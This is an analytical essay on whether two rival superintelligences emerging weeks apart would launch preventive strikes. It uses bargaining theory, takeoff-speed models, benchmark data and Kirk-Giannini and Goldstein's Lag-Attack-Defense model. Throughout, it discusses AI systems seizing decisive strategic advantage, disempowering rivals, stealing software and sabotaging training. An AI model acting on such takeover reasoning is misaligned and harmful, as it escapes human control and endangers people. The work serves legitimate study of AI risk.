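# Preventive strikes between superintelligences a few weeks apart

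## Two rival superintelligences and the bargaining theory of war

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop the balance of power from shifting against the attacker. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states, but it also applies to a hypothetical case in which two superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field) appear a few weeks apart with conflicting goals. Both may prefer a peaceful split of whatever they contest. But both are also improving fast, so terms that match their relative strength now may no longer match it a few days later, and the side that expects to lose ground has a reason to attack before that happens. The main tool for analyzing this case is the bargaining theory of war, a body of game theory that treats war as a failed negotiation.

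### The scenario

In this section, the leader is the system that began its rapid improvement first, and the laggard is the rival that follows the same path some days or weeks later. Both go through a fast takeoff, which here means a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or a few months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term more narrowly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days and a moderate one takes months or years. If takeoff lasts two days, a laggard three weeks behind has not begun when the leader finishes, but if it lasts three months, the two overlap for most of that time and have something to negotiate about while they do.

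*The polarity problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, describes a sequence of this kind. The first AI knows that it is first. A second system of similar strength could block its plans, whatever they are, so the first has a reason to disable every potential rival as soon as it can. The second AI can foresee this and has a reason to prepare a defence.

Nobody can enforce a deal between the two systems, since the scenario assumes that human governments cannot. Inside a country, people can trust a contract because the state will punish whoever breaks it. *Freeing Thucydides*, a forum essay on AI and great-power conflict, points out that rival powers have never had a global institution they could trust with the force needed to bind them.

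How much the leader needs a deal depends on whether it has a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition, "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination", then narrows the term to having effective countermeasures against every move an opponent could make. The narrower definition is more useful for two rivals, since a leader might be able to dominate every human institution and still be unable to counter a rival two weeks behind it.

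People disagree about how easily such an advantage arises, even with hindsight. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post from the same reading group, one reader gave the examples of Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred men each. Others replied that these victories were largely due to disease and large numbers of local allies. The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs. The reply was that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about human competitors in AI development, raises the more general possibility that progress may be too continuous for any single step in capability to let its owner dominate a rival one step behind. If so, a laggard with a delay of weeks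 still has a real chance of winning a fight, and the leader must take that into account.

### Why a better deal than war exists

War destroys things, so two sides that fight have less to share afterwards than before. Fearon built the modern theory on this observation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a convenient version of the mathematics.

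Suppose two superintelligences are contesting a prize of size 1, which might be all the computing power, energy and matter within reach, along with control over what happens to them. Let p be the leader's chance of winning a war, and let d be the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. The winner takes whatever is left. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the leader and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the laggard. These values add up to 1 − d, while a peaceful division would leave the whole prize to share.

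Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) uses figures that suit this case. Suppose one side, here the laggard, has a 30% chance of winning, and war destroys 20% of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the laggard and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the leader. Both sides do better than war under any peaceful split that gives the leader between 0.56 and 0.76. If the leader gets 0.66 and the laggard 0.34, for example, each gets 0.10 more than it would expect from fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range, and in this model its width always equals the share of the prize that war destroys.

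If the laggard starts with much less than 0.24, say 0.10, it would rather fight than accept the status quo. Even then, the leader does better by raising its offer than by letting war happen. Powell shows that if the leader offers exactly what fighting is worth to the laggard, here 0.24, the laggard does no better than in a war and the leader gets everything the war would have destroyed. The leader keeps 0.76, compared with 0.56 in a war.

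This argument holds even when the two are unevenly matched, as long as war is destructive. If the leader has a 99% chance of victory and war still destroys 20% of the prize, war is worth 0.792 to the leader, while a peaceful deal could leave it with as much as 0.992. The range of acceptable deals narrows as d shrinks. A leader that could switch off its rival while destroying only a thousandth of the prize could gain only that thousandth from a deal, and a slight doubt that the laggard would keep its word would outweigh the gain. Goldstein therefore limits the model to parties of roughly comparable power, since people who step on ant-hills do not bargain with the ants when the conflict does them almost no harm.

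So wherever the laggard can still do serious damage, both sides prefer some split to war. This raises what Powell calls the inefficiency puzzle, the question of why rational rivals would ever fight. Many explanations that sound sufficient do not solve it. Fearon objected that the older literature on war gave reasons why an attack might look attractive without showing what kept the two sides from an even better bargain. The lack of an enforcer means that nothing prevents an attack, but it does not by itself explain why either side would launch one that also harms itself.

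The same complaint applies to the argument that the first superintelligence will attack because rivals are inconvenient. The argument shows that the leader would prefer to have no rival, but so would most parties to most disputes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach their result partly because their simple model treats an attack on an undefended rival as certain to succeed and assumes the attacker loses nothing by attacking. In the bargaining model, this is the case where d is zero and the range vanishes.

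The literature has two standard answers to the puzzle. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot see, and has a reason to misstate them, so the two may fail to find a deal that exists. The second is the commitment problem. Both sides can see a deal that is better for them than war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it.

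For systems that are growing quickly, the commitment problem looks like the more stubborn of the two, and greater intelligence does little to solve it. In Fearon's account, rivals who agree exactly about their relative strength and understand each other's motives perfectly can still fight a preventive war if the coming shift in power is large enough compared with the losses from fighting. Two superintelligences with flawless forecasts would agree on how bad the laggard's position, or the leader's, was about to become, and the side facing decline could still have a reason to strike.

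### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) uses motive to distinguish preventive from pre-emptive strikes, which everyday speech conflates. A preventive attacker acts on the logic of "better now than later". Its rival is growing stronger, so it would rather fight today than bargain or fight from a weaker position in future. Levy's example of a limited preventive strike is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A pre-emptive attacker would prefer no war at all, but it expects an imminent attack and wants the advantage of striking first.

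The distinction matters because the two motives call for different reassurance. Proof that the rival is not about to attack would remove the pre-emptive motive but leave the preventive one almost unchanged. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side may strike even if it never expects to be attacked, because it wants to avoid the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger.

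Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both live in peace than have a gunfight in which either might die. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help as they do in trade, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. The same would hold between superintelligences if a successful first strike left the victim permanently unable to retaliate.

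Suppose that in the bargaining model the leader wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.5 if the laggard does, with d still at 0.2. Attacking first is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the leader and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to the laggard. A deal that kept both from attacking would have to give them a total of 1.04, but the whole prize is worth only 1. In general, no division is safe from a surprise attack if striking first rather than second changes a side's probability of winning by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to war, because only one of them can strike first, but neither can rely on the other to hold back.

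Powell argues that prevention and pre-emption share a mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. In preventive war, power shifts over time, while a first-strike advantage makes it shift when a side passes up the chance to attack. If the leader holds back and the laggard attacks, the leader's odds drop immediately from 0.8 to 0.5. When rivals plan and act at machine speed, outside observers may find it hard to tell prevention from pre-emption.

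### Which side is tempted

Levy's definition has a declining side and a rising side, and either superintelligence could be the declining one. Both are getting stronger in absolute terms. If the leader's improvements compound so that the gap widens, the laggard is in relative decline. If growth levels off, or the laggard copies the leader's methods, the leader's advantage shrinks and it becomes the declining side.

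*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on a forecast of AI development, illustrates the symmetry with an analogy about states. If Russia learns that America will have nuclear weapons next year, it can surrender or try some desperate scheme to wreck the programme. If America has the weapons and knows that Russia will have them next year, it can strike now or give up its advantage and live through a Cold War. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking in 1947, but the United States did not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which is also about states, says that some leaders on the side that is behind may turn to preventive action when a rival may gain an AI-based monopoly on power.

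States' past behavior gives some reason to expect the laggard to hold back. Levy notes that weaker states rarely launch preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing, because they already have a poor chance of winning. He names Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. A laggard that struck first would be in something like Japan's position, with poor odds that would get worse if it waited.

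The rising side can work out that its rival is tempted to attack before the shift in power is complete, and Goldstein observes that it may strike first for that reason. The declining side's preventive motive then gives the rising side a pre-emptive one. The case for striking first depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a forum post on war between AIs, argues that if defence is easier, building defences makes at least as much sense as attacking first.

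### From states to AI systems

Fearon and Powell wrote about governments and armies, but others have since applied the theory to AI. *Conflict*, a section of an AI safety textbook, lists power shifts, information problems and indivisible issues as possible causes of conflict between AI agents. Goldstein applies the model to a war between AI and humanity. Extending the theory to AI requires several assumptions, some safer than others.

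Applying the bargaining theory to two superintelligences assumes that each acts as one agent. Fearon makes the same assumption about states and says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. A superintelligence might run as many copies or as a coalition of different programs. Goldstein thinks this matters less than the structure of the game the superintelligences are playing. But Powell gives some reason for caution. He describes a mechanism in which factions inside a state cannot commit to a division among themselves and end up fighting, although a unified state would have stayed at peace. This extra cause of war could also apply to a loosely knit superintelligence.

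Each system also needs stable goals. In Fearon's commitment models, motives never change, so each side knows what the other wants now and will want next year. That is a strong assumption about software that is rewriting itself. If the leader's goals can drift as it improves, the laggard is in effect making a deal with a later system that never agreed to it, which adds to the commitment problem that the leader's growth already creates.

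The assumption that the rivals want divisible things is less restrictive than it seems, because they can draw lots for what they can't split. Energy and computing power are easy to divide. The final say over the future is not, but a lottery could give each rival a chance at it. Fearon mentions Mafia families that apparently avoided costly wars by drawing lots for construction contracts, and *Freeing Thucydides* suggests lotteries for AIs with mutually exclusive goals. With the figures used earlier, a lottery that gives the leader a 70% chance at the undamaged prize is worth 0.70 to the leader and 0.30 to the laggard, compared with 0.56 and 0.24 from war.

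A lottery could also replace war for a side that likes risk. Fearon assumed that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, but a commenter in KatjaGrace's reading group worried that an AI without human caution might accept a fifty-fifty bet on total victory or destruction that the United States would have refused. A lottery could offer such an AI the same bet without the damage of war. But the loser would have to honour the result, so the problem is again one of commitment, as Powell says of indivisible prizes generally.

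The model fails if each side values the other's losses for their own sake, because destruction then no longer leaves both sides worse off, and the surplus that makes peace possible disappears. *Freeing Thucydides* dismisses this case as fairly contrived. That seems right for goals that emerge by accident in training, but less clearly right for a system built to defeat a particular enemy.

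## How a lead of weeks becomes a gap in capability

The bargaining model starts from each side's chance of winning a war. Between two superintelligences, that chance depends on what each can do when they fight, but the scenario gives the lead in days. A three-week lead would make almost no difference if both systems improve slowly, but it could make an enormous difference if they double in capability every few days.

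### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that a lead in time could become a decisive lead in power even in a soft takeoff, a gradual one in which many projects advance together and learn from each other. Many people thought that no single project could pull far ahead under those conditions. Kokotajlo accepted Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, yet still gave a chance of 30% or more that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

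Kokotajlo's evidence came from military history. He compared states using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have stood at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. So a state with a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered everyone else, and if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

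Kokotajlo also explained how a lead like that might build up. Each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets innovates fastest. Its lead over the runner-up grows, even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more.

In early 2021 he withdrew part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. If one project has 90 more ideas than another, how long the second takes to catch up depends on how quickly it finds ideas. When everyone works ten times faster, the second project can find those 90 ideas in a tenth of the time.

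Kokotajlo compared the two kinds of lead to two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp, one after the other. If the first car enters the ramp three seconds before the second, it is still three seconds ahead on the highway, but the distance between them has grown. At 10 metres per second, three seconds is 30 metres, and at 30 metres per second it is 90. The seconds correspond to the calendar lead, the time the laggard needs to reach the leader's present capability. The metres correspond roughly to the capability gap, the difference in what the two can do at the same moment.

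If 90% of the first car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance between them still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a lot. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. If the leader has 21 secret ideas and the laggard gains one idea a day, the laggard is 21 days behind. If shared discoveries then raise the laggard's pace to ten ideas a day while the leader's stock of secret ideas grows only to 30, the gap shrinks to three days. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

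Two superintelligences a few weeks apart would each do most of their own research and have good reason to keep the results secret. The lead in time would therefore hold roughly steady, while the gap in capability would grow as progress sped up. Kokotajlo thought that even in a takeoff lasting several years, a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

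A commenter on the *Review* asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that there was probably a better model along those lines. Such a model seems right for a fight between two systems, because a rival can't use capabilities it doesn't have yet.

### Three growth curves with the same lead

Suppose the laggard repeats the leader's progress exactly, 21 days later. If C(t) is the leader's capability on day t, the laggard's capability is C(t − 21), and the capability gap is the ratio between them:

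G(t) = C(t) / C(t − 21)

This ratio only makes sense if capability is a quantity that can double, such as the number of human researchers a system could replace. The size of the gap then depends entirely on the shape of the growth curve.

**Exponential growth.** If capability doubles at regular intervals, a 21-day lead makes the leader 2ⁿ times as capable as the laggard, where n is the number of doublings in 21 days. This ratio is about 1.08 if capability doubles every six months, 1.6 if it doubles every month, and 8 if it doubles every week. The absolute difference keeps growing, but the ratio stays constant. If the odds in a war depend only on this ratio, exponential growth by itself does not shift power towards either side, however fast it is.

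Progress might also speed up as the systems improve. In the simplest case, the percentage growth rate is proportional to capability, so each doubling takes half as long as the last and capability becomes infinite at a finite date T. The laggard reaches that point 21 days later, so on day t the leader is 1 + 21/(T − t) times as capable as the laggard. That ratio is only 1.1 with 210 days left before T, but it is 2 with 21 days left and 8 with three days left. The lead stays at 21 days throughout, while the capability ratio keeps rising, mostly in the last few weeks.

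No real system becomes infinitely capable, so the leader must eventually hit a ceiling. Suppose two systems are three weeks apart, and both double in capability every week until they hit the same ceiling. The leader is 8 times as capable as the laggard until it stops growing. That ratio falls to 4 a week later and 2 after two weeks, and the laggard catches up after three.

The gap closes more slowly at first if growth was accelerating before the stop. If the leader stops three days before its date T, the gap is again 8, but it is still 5.7 a week later and 3.3 after two weeks. In either case, the gap lasts only about as long as the calendar lead once the leader stops, so the leader has about three weeks to use its superiority unless it can also slow the laggard down.

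The gap shrinks less abruptly if growth slows gradually as it approaches a ceiling. On a standard S-shaped curve that begins with weekly doublings, the gap has fallen from 8 to 4.5 when the leader is halfway to the ceiling. It is 1.8 three weeks later and 1.1 three weeks after that.

### How fast the curve might rise

Which of these curves is most realistic depends on how much AI can speed up the research that improves it. Forethought, a research organisation, modelled this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a period of rapid progress in which AI improves AI software, including algorithms, data and training methods. The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and it holds computing power constant.

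The model uses a standard equation from the economics of research. If S is the level of software, then

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

Here α is the weight of thinking, as opposed to computing power for experiments, in producing new software. The λ term reflects diminishing returns when many researchers work in parallel, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Better software does more research, which raises the growth rate, but the easier discoveries have already been made, which lowers it.

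The ratio r = λα/β determines which effect is stronger. If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the one before, and without a ceiling S would grow to infinity. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Forethought adds a ceiling by reducing r a little with every doubling until r reaches zero.

Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

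| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The result was about a 40% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into four months, and about a 10% chance that at least ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into a full year were about 60% and 20%. This is slower than some earlier forecasts. Bostrom, for example, thought a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks was plausible.

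If AI made three years of progress in four months, it would be advancing at nine times the recent pace, and a three-week lead would equal about 27 weeks of progress at recent rates. If it made ten years of progress in four months, the same lead would equal about 90 weeks. That is more than half the three years that Forethought counts between GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These figures are averages over the four months, so the gap would be larger when progress was fastest.

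The inputs also give a capability gap. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, counting as a doubling any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. With the median speed-up of 8, the doubling time falls to about 11 days, so a leader 21 days ahead would have software about 3.6 times as good as the laggard's. This ratio depends heavily on the speed-up, which is uncertain. It would be only 1.4 with a speed-up of 2 and about 160 with a speed-up of 32.

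Acceleration matters much less in Forethought's median case. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after which progress slows. The result looks like fast exponential growth that gradually flattens. The laggard would lose a little ground at first and then start to regain it. The gap would explode just before some date T only if r were much higher.

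### Objections to the estimates

Forethought has little confidence in its specific numbers, and its estimate of r shows why. It started from data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. It raised this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces smarter models, and then to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training. It then lowered the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware would be fixed, and finally to 1.2 because returns would worsen by 2030. Each adjustment is reasonable, but most are larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, the point at which progress stops accelerating.

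The estimate of the initial speed-up has a similar problem. Five AI researchers gave estimates ranging from 2 to 20 times faster for AI progress as a whole. Several other methods suggested that software progress would be 10 to 28 times faster. Forethought chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

The distance to the ceiling is even harder to estimate. Forethought guessed that human learning is between a hundred and a million times as efficient as the training of the first AI able to automate AI research, and that the ultimate limit is 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as human learning. Forethought also suggested that better data could improve efficiency by at most 300 times, and one critic asked why the limit should be 300 and not 3 million. The critic also worried that the equations and simulations made guesses look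 like evidence.

One of the model's authors conceded that the limits were especially speculative and that the true range should be wider. But he defended using a precise model because other people can put in their own numbers and see the results. When he raised the upper limit by a factor of a million, the chance of getting three years of progress in four months hardly changed, but the chance of getting fifteen years rose from almost nothing to about 10%. An error in the upper limit therefore matters most for the extreme cases, where a lead of weeks gives the greatest advantage.

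Another critic objected that the model converts a smarter AI into an equivalent number of extra copies, even though a superintelligence might make discoveries that no number of human-level researchers could make in the same time. The author replied that the model estimates how many average researchers are worth one slightly better researcher, then assumes that every further step up in ability is worth as much as the first. He agreed that this was a major source of uncertainty, and guessed that the steps might be worth more near the top of the human range. If that continues beyond that range, the model understates what a leader gains in three weeks.

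The model also omits factors that could slow or speed up progress. AI systems might run short of useful data, since they would have to generate much of it themselves instead of learning from the internet. The author called this omission one of the model's biggest weaknesses. Companies would also probably keep adding computing power, which would speed up the explosion, though he did not expect it to last much longer as a result. In a version of the model where AI gradually takes over research, the chance of ten years of progress in four months doubles from 12% to 24%, mainly because that version uses more optimistic inputs.

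### What stretches or shrinks a lead

All these calculations assume that the laggard follows the leader's path with a constant delay, but theft could suddenly shorten that delay. If the laggard steals a week-old copy of the leader's software, it is 7 days behind instead of 21. With weekly doublings, the gap falls from a factor of 8 to a factor of 2.

Kokotajlo expected theft and leaks to speed up much less than research, because they would still involve human institutions and roughly the same computer networks. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but took another four years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but secrets are much harder to keep across an entire economy than within one AI project.

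This argument is weaker when the spies and guards are superintelligent, since espionage might then speed up along with everything else. Stolen software is also useful much sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after stealing the design, whereas a laggard with enough suitable chips could run the leader's software almost immediately.

A leader can also extend its lead by holding others back. Kokotajlo gave the example of big corporations that lobby for regulations to keep competitors out. A superintelligence might buy up scarce chips or sabotage the laggard's training, although sabotage is close to an attack.

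Unequal computing power could matter more than who started first. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* attributes an American lead of about seven months over China in AI capabilities to a roughly tenfold advantage in computing power. With the median inputs to Forethought's equation, a system with ten times as much computing power for experiments makes software progress about twice as fast during takeoff, even before it uses the extra chips to run more copies of itself.

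Suppose the leader's capability doubles every two weeks, while the laggard has more chips and doubles every week. If the laggard starts from the same level 21 days later, it catches up 21 days after starting and then pulls ahead. If the leader has the extra chips instead, and the doubling times are swapped, its calendar lead grows by a day every day. A three-week lead is therefore a good guide to the capability gap only if the two sides have similar resources.

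Physical bottlenecks can make the gap open and close repeatedly. If each new generation of AI takes 30 days to train and the leader is 21 days ahead, the leader has a better generation for 21 days, its rival matches it for the next nine, and then the leader moves ahead again. However, training might get shorter as software improves. Forethought tested a version in which AI systems use some of their efficiency gains to train faster, and its results hardly changed.

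Unless a rival is vulnerable to hacking, software also has to affect the physical world before it can threaten the rival's machines. A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Review* similarly argued that ideas become capabilities unusually easily in software, but that a strategic threat must eventually involve other things. If a chip factory takes two years to build, starting three weeks earlier is a small advantage. The leader might be many times better at research but have almost the same number of chips, robots and power stations as its rival.

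The same commenter suggested that capabilities would advance at different times, each quickly when researchers first found a promising approach and more slowly later. The leader might then be slightly ahead in everything or far ahead in one important area. The laggard could even be better at something that matters in a war, such as finding security flaws.

### How close the leading developers are now

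The best public models are already uneven in this way, and the companies that make them are close in capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had reported in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead was worth about four months of progress.

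But OpenAI closed the gap within days. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied Fable 5.2. A company's score jumps when it releases a new model, so a lead on the index partly reflects who released one most recently. The index also leaves out unreleased models, so the true calendar lead is hard for outsiders and rivals to see.

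At 14 points a year, a 21-day lead is worth 0.8 points, which is smaller than the differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The ranking also changes from test to test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering work such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, but described it as bad at software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the same model second on its own index. In a race to self-improve, skill at software engineering and AI research probably matters more than the overall score.

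It is less clear whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

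The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later sounded more confident about AI's contribution in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, though. Artificial Analysis described the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, as a small gain in intelligence over another Gemini 4 model.

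The October and November statements can both be true. In Forethought's model, AI can do all the research without accelerating progress if improvements become harder to find as quickly as the AI gets better at finding them. A lab could therefore rely heavily on AI and still see a steady trend.

People are also still deeply involved in the work. AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but The News International reports that about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. When Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Forethought's simulation begins only when AI can do all of a company's AI research without people.

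## When a capability gap is enough to win

A more capable system cannot always defeat its rival. The bargaining model requires a probability of victory, so the next step is to convert the capability gap into one.

The record of wars and crises between states suggests that turning a capability gap into victory is difficult. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio, the standard measure of two states' relative military power, predicted the outcomes of military disputes barely better than random guessing. When they applied machine learning to the same underlying data, their new measure did about ten times better. The data contained information about who would prevail, but the ratio lost most of it.

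### From a ratio to a probability

Economists use a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources each side puts into a fight into each side's chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two main versions. The older one depends on the ratio of resources. If A is the leader's capability and B is the laggard's, the leader wins with probability

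p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

This assumes that both sides commit everything they have. The odds in the leader's favour are then the capability ratio raised to the power m. With a 21-day lead, the ratio is 1.6 if capability doubles every month and 8 if it doubles every week, which gives these chances of victory for the leader:

| Capability ratio | m = 1/3 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
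| 8 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The exponent m measures how decisive superior strength is. Hirshleifer first called it the mass effect parameter, and *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) renamed it the decisiveness parameter. A side that is eight times as strong has odds of winning of 8 to 1 when m is 1, and 64 to 1 when m is 2. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's probability of winning approaches 1, however small its advantage.

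A low m would suit a war that depends mostly on resources the leader has no more of than its rival. If both sides have similar hardware, for example, being eight times better at research might make the leader only twice as strong in a fight. This corresponds to m = 1/3, and it lowers the leader's chance of winning from 0.89 (at m = 1) to 0.67. Nobody has measured m for a war between superintelligences, and changing it can affect the leader's chance as much as changing the growth rate.

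Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − B)))

Here k plays the role of m. A side that commits nothing is certain to lose under the ratio formula but keeps some chance of winning under the difference formula. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield and full information. He thought the difference formula suited wars in which the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted.

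The choice of formula matters a great deal when both systems are growing. Suppose capability doubles every week, with the leader starting at 8 and the laggard at 1. They reach 16 and 2 after one week, and 32 and 4 after two. The ratio formula with m = 1 gives the leader 0.89 throughout, so the balance of power doesn't change. The difference formula with k = 0.1 gives the leader 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.94, which is a sharp shift against the laggard. Hwang, an economist who has compared the two formulas, says there is no consensus about which is more realistic.

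Two rivals could both stay disarmed under the difference formula, but not under the ratio formula. Under the ratio formula, if neither has any forces, the smallest force raises its owner's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Under the difference formula, a small force raises that chance only slightly. In Hirshleifer's example, where the prize is worth 100 and k is 0.04, the first unit of force uses resources worth 1 and adds only 1 to its owner's expected winnings, so neither side gains by arming.

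### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take a different approach and measure everything in time. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has four durations:

- **Lag time** runs from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the laggard's. It is the calendar lead.
- **Takeoff time** runs from a system's creation until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
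- **Attack time** is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place.

The simplest version makes eight assumptions. There are only two systems, and each knows which of them is ahead. The leader can only attack, the laggard can only defend, and both do so as soon as they can. They interact only once, neither knows what the other has chosen, and they cannot bargain. An attack succeeds if and only if the defence is unfinished.

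Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader's attack is complete after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The laggard's defence is complete after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out, so the leader wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the lag is 21 days and the laggard needs seven days after its takeoff to build a defence, so the leader has 28 days to win. A 14-day attack succeeds, ending a week before the laggard finishes its takeoff. A 35-day attack fails, because the laggard has had a defence in place for a week. The three-week lead decides the war in the 14-day case, since without it that attack would also have failed.

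Takeoff time doesn't affect the result because the model assumes it is the same for both systems. If the laggard's takeoff were ten days shorter than the leader's, perhaps because it had learned from the leader's mistakes, the leader would have only 18 days. The 14-day attack would still succeed, but a 20-day attack no longer would. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff times may differ. For example, keeping a system aligned with human values might make it slightly less capable than an unaligned rival. The model can include different takeoff times, but it then needs more estimates.

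Another reason the shape of the takeoff doesn't matter in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model is that success is all or nothing. Bostrom had argued that the shape does matter, using the example of a project six months ahead of its rival. The project needs nine months to reach the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself and progress speeds up, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. It gets there three months before its rival reaches the first point. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape makes no difference in their model because relative capability does not affect whether an attack succeeds. They add that this reply fails if the odds of victory depend on relative strength, as they do in a contest success function.

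Even in the simple model, greater capability matters if it shortens attack and defence, so a lead of weeks is most dangerous when both sides can act in days. If both systems in the earlier example could work five times as fast, the 35-day attack that failed would take seven days and the seven-day defence would take 1.4, but the lag would still be 21 days. The leader would have 22.4 days for a seven-day attack and would win easily. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the reverse case, with an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51. The attack just succeeds, but it fails if a shortage of resources makes both attack and defence take 50% longer.

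### How likely a single winner is

Since nobody knows these durations, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with guesses. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence alone is longer than the attack. It might also win if neither is, because the two together might still be longer than the attack. So adding up the probabilities of the certain cases gives a minimum chance of a single winner.

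For example, someone might expect a lag of months, attacks that take days and defences that take about half as long as attacks. They might assign a probability of 0.90 to the lag being the longest of the three and 0.02 to the defence being the longest. The chance of a single winner is then at least 0.92. The remaining 0.08 is the probability that the attack takes longest, in which case the result could go either way.

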